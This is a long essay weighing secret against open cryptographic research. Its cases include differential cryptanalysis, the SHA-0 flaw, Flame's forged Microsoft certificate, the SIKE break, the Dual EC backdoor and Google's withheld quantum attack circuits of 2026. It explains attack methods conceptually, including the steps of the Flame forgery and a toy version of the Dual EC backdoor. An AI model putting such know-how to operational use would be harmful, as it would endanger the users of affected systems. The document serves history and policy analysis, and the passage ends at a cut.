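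Ellis changed his mind when he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone about secure speech. In that scheme the receiver adds noise to the line while the other person talks, and then subtracts it, which he can do because he made it. An eavesdropper hears speech buried in noise. The two people have shared no key. Ellis saw that this worked because the receiver took part in the scrambling, and wondered if the same could be true of ordinary encryption. He thought of a proof in bed one night. It used three enormous tables, and the eavesdropper could have copies of them all:

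1. The receiver picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry to the sender.
2. The sender looks up that entry together with her message in the second table, and sends back what she finds.
3. The receiver looks up her reply together with his secret number in the third table, which gives him the message.

If the numbers are large and the first two tables are random enough, the eavesdropper cannot work backwards. Ellis circulated this proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. Nobody could have built such tables, so it showed only that secure encryption without a shared secret key was possible. Ellis was weak in number theory and left the search for a practical version to his colleagues.

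Clifford Cocks found a method of non-secret encryption in November 1973. It was a special case of RSA in which the public exponent is always the product of the two primes, whereas RSA allows almost any public exponent. About two months later, Malcolm Williamson proposed a scheme in which a message travels between two people three times as each adds and then removes a layer of encryption. His January 1974 paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, lists the extra traffic as a drawback. He later found a simpler method, the key agreement that Alice and Bob carried out with the numbers 23 and 5, but did not write it up until August 1976. Diffie and Hellman published the same method that November.

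GCHQ kept all this work secret until December 1997. Diffie accepted the agency's claim to have invented the same thing independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical system, while Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took about five months after *New Directions in Cryptography* appeared. They may have been quicker or luckier, but Diffie and Hellman had also put the problem to every mathematician who read the journal, whereas Ellis could share it only with people who had clearances. Open researchers also found a type of public-key system that GCHQ had missed, based on working out which of a set of weights add up to a given total, though it turned out to be weak.

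It is hard to say what Britain gained from its lead, because Ellis deliberately mentions no applications. He and his colleagues had found a way to make codes rather than break them, so nobody needed the time to repair anything.

### Differential cryptanalysis

The longest known lead of secret over open research was in an attack on ciphers such as DES. DES passes a message through 16 rounds. In each round it mixes in part of the key and looks up the results in eight tables called S-boxes.

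In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that she has chosen. The two messages differ in the same places in every pair. For example, 1010 and 0110 differ in the first two places, so their difference is 1100. Mixing the key 0011 into both gives 1001 and 0101, whose difference is still 1100. Any other key would also leave the difference unchanged, so the attacker can follow it without knowing the key.

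For a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example from the first S-box. When two inputs differ by 110100, only eight of the 16 possible output differences occur, and one of those occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. An attacker can combine such likely steps to predict a trail of differences through the whole cipher. Most pairs do not follow the trail, but a pair that comes out with the predicted difference probably did, and from that the attacker can deduce parts of the key.

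Don Coppersmith helped design DES at IBM, where the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The team chose S-boxes in which, for any nonzero input difference, no output difference occurs for more than eight of the 32 input pairs, so each S-box on a trail cuts the chance of success at least fourfold. They also arranged the connections so that a trail passes through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes a round. A 12-round trail therefore passes through at least about 19 S-boxes, which leaves a chance of success of at most one in 275 billion.

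After discussions with the NSA, the team did not publish its design rules. Coppersmith explains that publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

Outsiders began to catch up in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started work on the method that year. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on eight rounds of DES but did not explain how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how to break eight rounds of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and up to 15 of its 16 rounds faster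 than by trying every key.

Biham and Shamir later found an attack on all 16 rounds of DES, but it required the target's machine to encrypt about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker. The result attracted so much interest because that number is far smaller than the 72 quadrillion possible keys. The attack was still useless in practice, since an attacker can try keys on her own computers but needs the target's machine to encrypt the chosen messages.

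The secret had therefore lasted 14 to 16 years. The public does not know what American code-breakers read with its help in that time. One known harm is that many people took IBM's silence as a sign that DES had a hidden weakness, when the company was in fact hiding a strength. Boak said in his lectures that the NSA's analysts still knew of no way to break DES except trying every key. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the cipher's strength to colleagues, so his remark supports Coppersmith's account.

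Secrecy also left other designers, including Americans, unprotected. In 1991 Biham and Shamir used differential cryptanalysis to break versions of Khafre and Snefru, two of the designs in Merkle's 1989 paper for Xerox. Xerox had designed its cipher without knowing about the attack, which another American company had known about for 15 years.

### The flaw in SHA-0

A hash function reduces a document to a short digest, and a digital signature normally covers only that digest. If a forger can find a collision, meaning two documents with the same digest, she can get someone to sign the harmless one, then attach the signature to the other.

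Collisions always exist, because there are more documents than digests. They are easier to find than one might expect, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has a better than even chance of containing two with the same birthday. With a 160-bit digest, a forger would need about 2⁸⁰ attempts, rather than 2¹⁶⁰. A hash function has a serious weakness if someone can find a collision in noticeably fewer attempts.

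The NSA designed a hash function for civilian use, and NIST adopted it as a standard in May 1993. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a "minor flaw" in their own design. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) described a one-line repair that July but did not explain the flaw. The repaired version, SHA-1, received final approval in April 1995, and cryptographers now call the original SHA-0.

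The line in question concerns how SHA-0 expands a message from 16 words of 32 bits each to 80 words, one for each step. Each new word is a bit-by-bit combination of four earlier words, so each of its bits depends only on the bits in the same position in those words. The repair rotates every new word by one place, which mixes the positions.

In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998), Chabaud and Joux explained why this matters. They worked for a French military electronics centre but published openly. Their attack, which is related to differential cryptanalysis, changes one bit of a word and then changes chosen bits in the next five words to cancel the effects. The stretching rule fixes most of the 80 words, so the attacker cannot make these changes wherever she likes. But in SHA-0 the bit positions never mix, so she can consider one position at a time. That leaves only 65,536 patterns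 of changes to check, of which 128 meet the basic conditions. The best gave a collision after about 2⁶¹ attempts, roughly 500,000 times fewer than 2⁸⁰.

The same method failed against SHA-1. Chabaud and Joux had a pattern for SHA-0 with 27 changes, but calculated that one for SHA-1 would almost certainly need at least 100. Each change divides the chance of success by at least four.

It seems very likely that the NSA had found this same flaw, since the repair stops the attack. If so, the NSA's lead was a little over four years. It may have been longer, because the NSA could have known of the flaw for some time before April 1994. The lead was closer to three years if one counts an attack that the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang found in 1997.

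Supporters of secrecy can reasonably cite this case. The agency told people which function to stop using, gave them a better one, and withheld only the method of attack. The standard was a year old, so few products depended on it. Although outsiders could see from the repair exactly which line was at fault, they took at least three years to work out the attack. However, until Chabaud and Joux supplied independent evidence, users had only the NSA's word that the change made the function stronger, and the suspicion over DES gave some of them reason to doubt it.

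The repair lasted until February 2005, when a team announced a break of SHA-1 as well. In *Submissions Requested for Crypto Hash Workshop* (2005), NIST asked researchers to help choose what to do next. It is not public whether the NSA already knew of that weakness.

### The collision attack in Flame

MD5 is an older hash function with a 128-bit digest. Wang and colleagues produced real MD5 collisions in 2004, but the two files could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data, which limited what a forger could do. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues removed this limit with a "chosen-prefix" attack, which adds a short block to each of two quite different documents so that their digests match. The following year they used an improved version to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate secure websites. Microsoft then banned MD5 from the certificates it relied on, effective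 15 January 2009.

It overlooked one of its own services, which issued licences for remote-access software. The makers of Flame, a spying program that investigators discovered in May 2012, mostly on computers in Iran, took advantage of this in about February 2010:

1. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest. One was an ordinary licence, and the other allowed its holder to sign software as Microsoft.
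2. They got Microsoft's service to sign the licence, and copied the signature to the other certificate.
3. They used that certificate to sign Flame as a Windows update.
4. An infected computer then posed as a gateway to Microsoft's update service, and passed Flame to other computers on its network as a security patch.

Flame's makers produced the collision with a variant that nobody had published. Stevens, who worked at CWI, a research institute in Amsterdam, had expected to find that they had used his own method, for which his team had released a program in June 2009. He thought the variant's designers had probably begun work on it before the program came out, and he called it "world-class cryptanalysis".

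Closer study made the Flame attack look less impressive. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of the attack from a single certificate. They estimated that each collision took about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on 560 cores. The published method needed about 27 times less work. They concluded that the designers were real experts but found "no indications at all of superior techniques". The attack also built on Wang's published work. One or more governments almost certainly made Flame, and Fillinger and Stevens cite a Washington Post report that the United States and Israel made it together.

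So by 2010 the secret team was not clearly ahead of the public. It may have been ahead earlier, but we cannot tell from the certificate.

Nobody rediscovered the Flame variant independently. Stevens learned of it because its makers had used it on other people's computers. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, could think of no other case, outside espionage and war, of unpublished cryptanalysis being used in an attack of this kind. He would have expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to expose a new technique this way. An agency that only reads intercepted messages leaves no such evidence, which is one reason a technique used only for that purpose can stay secret much longer.

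### How much time secrecy bought

| Result | Known in secret | Public in | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6½ years |
| The RSA method | November 1973 | April 1977 | Almost 3½ years |
| Diffie–Hellman key agreement | Between early 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
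| The flaw in SHA-0 | April 1994 or earlier | 1997 to 1998 | At least 3 to 4 years |
| Flame's MD5 attack | February 2010 or earlier | June 2009, by a cheaper method | None shown |

The number of outsiders working on a question probably explains much of the variation in how long they took to rediscover secret results. In 1974 hardly anyone without a clearance was attacking modern ciphers, so differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for a long time. By the late 1980s enough people were doing so that several found it within about two years. Outsiders also work faster when they know there is something to find, which may be why they matched Google's withheld quantum circuits in about two months in 2026.

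Three of the six rows in the table come from one small group at GCHQ, and the Flame attack was a variation on something already public, so the table doesn't establish a steady decline from 16 years to nothing.

The table is also a biased sample because it includes only secrets that have come out. Ellis writes that agencies normally release such secrets only after keeping them clearly brings no further benefit. If the NSA made a discovery in 1990 that no outsider has matched, its lead is now 36 years, but the discovery cannot appear in the table. The true average lead is therefore probably longer than these cases suggest. There may be a smaller error in the other direction, since an agency has little reason to publicise a secret that outsiders matched within a month. Studies of how often separate people find the same software flaw offer larger samples, but most of those flaws take much less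 mathematics to find.

Public rediscovery is also an imperfect measure, because the NSA mainly wants to know when rivals such as the Soviet Union or China have found a result, and their code-breakers do not publish. In 1977 nothing in the open literature showed that Britain had discovered RSA first. Similarly, a Soviet mathematician could have discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980 without anybody in the West hearing of it. The lead times in the table are therefore upper limits on how long a government had a result to itself.

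Time also does little for defenders unless somebody uses it. NIST and the NSA used theirs well with SHA-0, and DES protected its users from the start. The designers of FEAL and Khafre did not benefit from the same 14 years, because nobody had told them their ciphers needed fixing.

Boak described another way secrecy could help a defender. An opponent who wants to break a new cipher machine has to find out who will use it, where and on what frequencies, and then move people and equipment into place, which may take years. He thought that if the NSA could introduce a major system with complete surprise, its users might be safe for some years even if it had a fatal flaw, but he added that the agency had never managed to do so. No one could introduce a civilian standard by surprise, because thousands of companies need its details to build it into their products.

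### SIKE and Rainbow

The second claim, that open attack makes codes stronger, was tested in 2022 with SIKE, a candidate in NIST's contest for post-quantum standards. In SIKE, a user starts from a public elliptic curve, takes a secret route through a vast network of other curves, and publishes the curve where the route ends. Finding the route from its two ends appears to be very hard. But two users can reach a shared key only if each also publishes where their secret route sends certain marker points on the starting curve.

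Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, worked out the route from those points using a theorem from 1997, which let them test a guess about one small part of the route separately from the rest. In the smallest version of SIKE, a route has 137 steps with three choices at each, so there are more than 10⁶⁵ possible routes. An attacker who can check each step before moving to the next can find the right route with a few hundred tests.

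Castryck and Decru (2023) recount in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying method in 2011, and that NIST advanced SIKE to the contest's fourth round on 5 July 2022. Their attack appeared online 25 days later. Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* reports that the attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes and the strongest in under 21 hours, using one core of an ordinary processor. Sutherland (2022) reports in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that it also took less than five minutes to solve a puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. SIKE's designers now say that nobody should use it.

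Another candidate had failed that February, when a researcher broke a version of the signature scheme Rainbow in 53 hours on a laptop.

Inside Quantum Technology's *Moody* presents the end of SIKE as proof that NIST's process works. In one sense it was, because a contest that invites attacks had removed a broken system before it became a standard. But Dustin Moody, who helped run the contest, also said that NIST had seen no sign of weakness in SIKE until Castryck and Decru's paper appeared. Specialists had studied the method for 11 years, and the theorem needed for the attack had been in print the whole time. If Castryck and Decru had had their idea ten years later, SIKE might have been protecting real traffic. Surviving public attack is evidence of strength, but surviving 11 years of it from a fairly small group of specialists was clearly not enough evidence.

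The number of people who have tried to break a system matters, as well as how long they had. In 1981 Boak reasonably doubted RSA, partly because factoring had been a curiosity with no commercial use and he saw no sign that many good minds had worked on it. RSA then gave mathematicians a reason to work on factoring, and their failed attempts since have given its users more reason to trust it.

### Yilei Chen's lattice algorithm

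Readers can catch a faulty attack as well as a faulty cipher. On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University in Beijing posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, which described a fast quantum method for solving a problem called learning with errors. The problem is to find a set of secret numbers from a long list of simple equations that use them, when a small random error has been added to each answer. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. The errors make it a lattice problem, and the main post-quantum standards depend on versions of it.

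Chen's method did not work on the versions of the problem used in those standards. It still alarmed cryptographers because they had believed that no fast quantum method existed for such problems, and because a first attack often leads to better ones. Specialists dropped other work to read the paper. On 18 April Chen added a note saying that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a mistake in the ninth step of the algorithm, and that he did not know how to correct it.

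If Chen had instead given the paper to a government agency that kept it secret, the agency's own mathematicians might well have found the mistake, since two readers found it independently in eight days. If they had missed it, officials could have started to steer people away from lattice systems without saying why, and outsiders could not have corrected them. Open publication had a drawback too, because during those eight days companies planning their migration had to wonder if they had chosen the wrong replacement.

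### The Dual EC random number generator

Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict those numbers doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods of generating such numbers, including Dual EC, which the NSA had designed. Dual EC used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and NIST did not explain in the standard how the NSA had chosen them.

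In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained why this mattered in a short conference talk. A simplified example can use the numbers from Alice and Bob's key agreement instead of the curve. The two public constants are 5 and 10, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23.

1. The generator holds a secret number, 7. It computes 5⁷ and outputs the remainder, 17.
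2. It computes 10⁷ and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next secret number.
3. The person who chose the constants knows that 10 is the remainder of 5³. She takes the output, 17, raises it to the power 3 and gets the remainder 14.

She now has the generator's secret number and can calculate the next output, 13, and all later ones. Anyone else would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10, which is the problem that protects Alice and Bob. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so she would have to test about 65,000 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer.

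Shumow and Ferguson could prove that such a number existed, but not that the NSA had it. Dual EC stayed in the standard for years. In September 2013, newspapers reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into a 2006 standard. NIST promptly advised people to stop using Dual EC, and dropped it from its recommendations in 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual EC the default in a popular set of programming tools. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

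Open researchers found the danger in about 14 months, but it took a leak six years later to get rid of it. Public scrutiny can show that a system is suspect, but someone still has to act on the finding. In this case, NIST had relied on the NSA's expertise, and companies that wanted government approval for their products had good reason to follow NIST.

The weakness in Dual EC did not stay under one agency's control. Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own constant. In 2012 intruders secretly replaced that constant in Juniper's software, which would have let them decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper did not discover the change until December 2015.

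### Whether public attacks arm attackers

An obvious objection to open research is that criminals and foreign spies read the same papers as everyone else. When Castryck and Decru published their attack on SIKE, they released a working program with the paper. It ran in Magma, a specialist mathematics package. About a week later, NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* described a version for SageMath, which is free software.

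Releasing the attack program on the first day did little harm because few people depended on SIKE. One messaging service, xx messenger, used SIDH, the method underlying SIKE, as a second layer on top of conventional encryption. On the day it learned of the attack, xx network told users in an announcement titled *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)"* that their messages were still safe and that it would replace the broken layer. If SIKE had been the only protection on half the world's web traffic, releasing the program that day would have been reckless, and anyone with recordings of past traffic could have read those too.

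MD5 is a better example for those who favour secrecy, because millions of computers still accepted it when the attacks appeared. Flame's makers started from Wang's published work, so publication did help them. But the same line of research also led Microsoft to ban MD5 from most of its certificates before Flame's makers forged theirs, and Stevens used it to build the tool that exposed them. Keeping Wang's method secret in 2004 would have denied it to Flame's makers only if they could not have found it themselves, and they were evidently capable cryptanalysts.

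Stevens and his colleagues had also tried to limit the harm by waiting to release their program until June 2009, five months after Microsoft's ban took effect. They believed that nobody was still signing with MD5 by then. A longer delay would have helped only if Microsoft had used the extra time to look for the service it had forgotten.

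## Google's withheld quantum attack circuits, March to June 2026

On 31 March 2026 Google announced a quantum attack on elliptic-curve keys that needed far fewer computing resources than earlier attacks, but it kept secret the circuits that made the reduction possible. The case is unusually well documented because Google explained its reasons at the time, outsiders tested its method in public, and the researcher who had found the improvement later wrote about the pressure not to publish it.

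### The new estimates

Babbush and colleagues estimated that the attack would need no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either version would run on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. Daniel Litinski's 2023 design, which had the fewest gates of any earlier design, needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits as theirs.

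The attack might be fast enough to steal a bitcoin payment in transit. Half of the calculation depends only on the curve, so a thief could do that half in advance. Once a payment exposed the payer's public key, the quantum computer would need about 9 more minutes to find the secret key. Bitcoin takes 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so the thief would have a reasonable chance of redirecting the money first.

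Such a theft requires fast hardware, such as superconducting circuits. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms take 100 to 1,000 times longer per operation. Babbush and colleagues expect early versions of these slower machines to threaten only keys that stay exposed for days or longer.

### Google's contact with the US government

On the day of the announcement, Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government" and had developed a way for others to check the result without giving attackers a guide. They urged other research teams to do the same. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that Google had developed the approach "in coordination with the US government", which suggests closer involvement than Google's wording does.

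Neither account mentions an order or a request to withhold the circuits. It is not public which officials Google spoke to, whether they saw the circuits, or whether they changed anything.

In June, Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", but did not say from whom. The worry he describes is that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. Officials may well have shared that worry, but so may his colleagues, since Google had just set 2029 as the target for its own migration. His account is consistent with Google choosing to hold back and keeping the government informed, though it doesn't rule out some private persuasion by officials.

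### Google's case for withholding

Google's quantum team had published its earlier attacks in full, including its designs for breaking 2,048-bit RSA. Babbush and colleagues argued that this had become too risky, because detailed instructions could help whoever first gained access to a large quantum computer.

They based their argument on coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, in which researchers delay publishing a flaw until the people responsible have had time to fix it. The delay is typically a few months, but often longer for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in hardware or technical standards. Weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography are hard to fix because it is so widely used.

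The argument for withholding details is stronger for this attack than for most software flaws. The maker of a faulty program needs the details to fix it. A bank deciding when to replace its elliptic-curve keys needs to know how large a quantum computer would threaten them, but the replacement is the same whichever circuit the attacker uses. Google could therefore publish the estimate and withhold the circuit, which defenders mostly did not need. Babbush and colleagues thought that complete silence would also be dangerous, because people who overestimated the computing resources an attack required might delay migrating.

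They also considered attackers who use someone else's machine. A hacker might break into it, a criminal might threaten its staff, or a paying customer might misuse it. The operator could refuse to run Shor's algorithm, but a skilled customer might disguise the program. Such attackers may know little about quantum circuits, so having to design one would be an obstacle.

Withholding is also easier to reverse than publication. Judge Warren gave much the same reason for stopping the hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

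The main weakness in Google's argument is that coordinated disclosure normally comes with a deadline. Google's own security research team, Project Zero, is known for setting strict ones. Babbush and colleagues gave no date for releasing the circuits, and it is hard to see what date they could have chosen, because an embargo that lasted until every vulnerable key was gone would never end. An early payment format exposed the public keys for about 1.7 million bitcoins. Most of these coins have not moved since 2009, probably because their owners have lost the secret keys, and nobody can move the coins to a safer address without those keys.

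### How the zero-knowledge proof works

Google wanted people to believe its estimate without seeing the circuits. It was particularly concerned about cryptocurrencies, because their value depends on public confidence and an unsupported claim that someone could soon break them might itself do damage. It therefore published a zero-knowledge proof for each of the two circuits.

The proofs cover the most computationally demanding part of the attack, adding two points on the curve. Shor's algorithm has to process 512 bits here, and Google's version takes them 16 at a time, which would require 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first addition, and extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three, leaving 28. In the circuit with fewer qubits, each addition takes up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates, plus about 200,000 for looking up points in a table. Multiplying by 28 gives about 81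 million gates, within the 90 million that Google announced.

Google produced each proof as follows:

1. It wrote the secret circuit as a list of simple operations and gave the list to a checking program. The program is public, but the list is not.
2. The program computed a hash of the circuit and published it. If Google ever releases the circuit, anyone can check that it is the same one.
3. The program used the circuit itself to generate 9,024 test inputs. Changing any part of the circuit changes the tests, so Google could not pick easy tests in advance.
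4. A simulator inside the program ran the circuit on every input and would have stopped if any answer had been wrong. An ordinary computer can do this because Google used only types of operation that are easy to simulate one input at a time.
5. The program counted the qubits and gates and checked that they were within the published limits.
6. Other software turned the record of this run into a short proof that the program had finished successfully. Anyone can verify the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the circuit.

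A cheat could in principle pass by luck, as with the coin tosses in the identification scheme of Fiat, Shamir and Feige. But a circuit that was wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs would have only about a one in 10³⁹ chance of passing all 9,024 tests. Google did not need to show that the circuit was always right, because Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional errors.

A reader of *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a blog post by the quantum-computing researcher Scott Aaronson, objected that nobody can learn anything from the hash of an unknown circuit. Gidney replied that the proof shows the hash belongs to a circuit that passed the tests. The objection would have been right if Google had published only the hash.

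The proofs don't show how the circuits work or whether a better one exists. They also don't cover the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, so readers have to judge its hardware assumptions as they would in any other paper. The proofs rely on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge them, though this doesn't matter while no such computer exists.

### The Trail of Bits forgery

About two weeks later, on 17 April, the security company Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, with a proof that looked better than Google's. The paper presented a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's best figures were 1,175 qubits, 17 million operations and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. The Trail of Bits proof passed Google's own verification.

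Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found bugs in the checking program rather than made an advance in quantum computing. One bug let a circuit use Toffoli gates that the program didn't count, and his circuit actually used almost 6 million. Another let a circuit erase a qubit, which a real quantum circuit cannot do because its gates have to be reversible. Google fixed the bugs and updated its proofs, and Trail of Bits said the company's scientific claims were unaffected.

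The zero-knowledge method had worked correctly. It showed that the program had accepted a circuit, but the program should have rejected it. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs do not remove the need for trust. People who would otherwise have relied on experts to read the design now have to rely on programming languages, compilers and proof software.

A claim of zero Toffoli gates would have made any specialist suspicious, but a forger could have claimed 10 per cent fewer gates than Google, and nobody could have told from the proof that anything was wrong. That is a serious problem for a method that Google chose partly to prevent false alarms. Google did publish the checking program with clear instructions, which Ryan said was the only reason he could find the bugs.

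### André Schrottenloher's open circuits

At the start of June, about two months after Google's announcement, a researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes published circuits of nearly the same size. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explained the design in full and came with the code. In the table, the gate count for the whole attack covers 28 point additions and their table lookups. The whole attack needs about 16 more qubits than a single point addition.

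| Circuit | Qubits for one addition | Toffoli gates for one addition | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

His circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and about 10 per cent fewer gates. They gave correct answers on 10,000 random inputs. He included a version that works for other curves of this general type but needs about 50 per cent more gates.

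The main idea came from a paper that Google's own researchers had published in late 2025 about a different quantum algorithm, Decoded Quantum Interferometry. It concerns division, which is the most expensive part of adding two points. The circuit has to divide using only remainders. For example, if the prime is 13, then 4 divided by 5 is 6, because 5 × 6 = 30 leaves the remainder 4. The calculation can run in two stages:

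1. Start with 13 and 5, and keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger as many times as it will go. This gives 13 − 2 × 5 = 3, then 5 − 1 × 3 = 2, then 3 − 1 × 2 = 1. Record how many times each subtraction was made: 2, 1, 1.
2. Start again with 0 and 4, and use the recorded numbers. This gives 0 − 2 × 4 = −8, then 4 − 1 × (−8) = 12, then −8 − 1 × 12 = −20. Adding 13 twice gives the answer, 6.

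Earlier designs ran both stages side by side and had to store all the numbers at once. Separating the stages saves qubits, because the numbers in the first stage shrink as the record grows. Starting the second stage with 4 also saves a separate multiplication. The real circuits use a version with halving, swapping and subtraction, which suits binary numbers better. The 2025 paper calls the record a "dialog".

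Schrottenloher said he was following the earlier practice of making results fully reproducible. He did not try to answer Google's case for secrecy, which he thought was outside his paper's scope.

### Why Gidney changed his mind

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. He wrote that a year earlier he had found a way to run these attacks with about a tenth of the resources, and had meant to publish it, as he had with similar work. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a code-breaking quantum computer within a few years, but he put the chance above 10 per cent, which was high enough for him to take the objections to publishing seriously.

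The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney admits he was easy to persuade because he had always wanted to publish one. He did not expect the secret to last the year. He and his colleagues knew that their 2025 paper contained the key technique and that anyone who read their earlier work carefully could work out the rest.

He now thinks these proofs would fail even without such a clue. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number working on one question could easily grow a hundredfold. The announcement also shows them that a solution exists, so they don't waste time wondering whether the search is hopeless. And if code-breaking machines existed, a proof would reveal to criminals and governments whom to threaten for the method. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

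His account is good evidence because he helped design the experiment and was admitting that it had failed. But he is one of nine authors, and Google does not appear to have adopted his view as policy. Unusually, the secret's main idea had also already been published, so a discovery without a published precursor might stay secret longer.

The dates give some support to his point about attention. By his account, the improvement stayed secret for about ten months before the announcement and two months after it. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days from Google's paper to the open circuits. However, the technique Schrottenloher used had been public only since late 2025, so he could not have read about it during the first few months of secrecy. One case is not enough to tell how much time the announcement saved him. The improvement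 stayed secret for much less time than differential cryptanalysis, which was out of public view for at least 14 years.

Other groups were already working on the problem, and a team in Beijing published its own design within days of Google's announcement. In *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of logical qubits to 1,333, from 2,124 in an earlier design of the same general kind. Their method needs about 16 billion gates by the main term of their formula, far more than Google's. They wrote that they could not compare the two designs explicitly because Google had not disclosed the details of its own.

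### The contest that followed

Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper, expected more secrecy. In *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*, realmscape quotes him as saying "From now on, assume state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored." He thought researchers might withhold them for moral or commercial reasons, or under pressure from governments.

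Within months, Drake also co-authored a paper that made better circuits public. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest to improve the point-addition circuit. Gidney says the contest was a direct consequence of Google's paper. More than 100 people took part, and AI agents did much of the programming and testing. Each accepted entry went into a public repository, where others could build on it.

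The contest scored circuits by multiplying the number of qubits by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million gates, and its score was half that of Google's low-gate circuit. This comparison slightly favours the contest entry, because entries could assume that one of the two points was an ordinary known number. In the real attack, that point comes from a table and is in a quantum superposition. When Long and colleagues adapted the winning circuit to allow for this, it needed 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, which was still fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits.

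Like Google's test, the contest derived 9,024 inputs from each circuit, and participants learned to get a new set by changing an irrelevant part of the circuit. A circuit that fails on one input in 2,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing all 9,024, but it will probably pass at least once in a hundred or so attempts. About half of the changes that Long and colleagues audited included a new draw of inputs. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that a circuit is right at least 99 per cent of the time, which is all Google claimed, but poor evidence that it never fails.

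Estimates for the whole attack continued to fall. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from a September design with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates. Google's design needed 70 million gates for the same number of qubits. The September team estimated that a trapped-ion machine with 20,000 physical qubits could carry out the attack in 26 days. Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 shorter runs of about 12 million gates each. This takes more work in total, but the machine has to avoid errors for less time in each run.

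Hardware researchers have also used the open designs. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (October 2026), an estimate for a type of qubit with some built-in protection against errors, includes an elliptic-curve attack that uses the recorded-division method.

These later papers show a drawback of secrecy that Google's argument leaves out. In March 2026 Google told defenders what computing resources the attack would need, but a company planning a migration that will take years also needs to know how far that requirement is likely to fall. Outsiders could hardly judge that while the circuits were secret. When a reader asked Aaronson in April whether large reductions were still to come, he could say only that further improvements were almost certain. Once a design was public, more than 100 people could try to improve it, and planners could see how quickly they succeeded. The same work would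 also help an attacker who had a machine to run it on.

### The comparison with fission research in 1940

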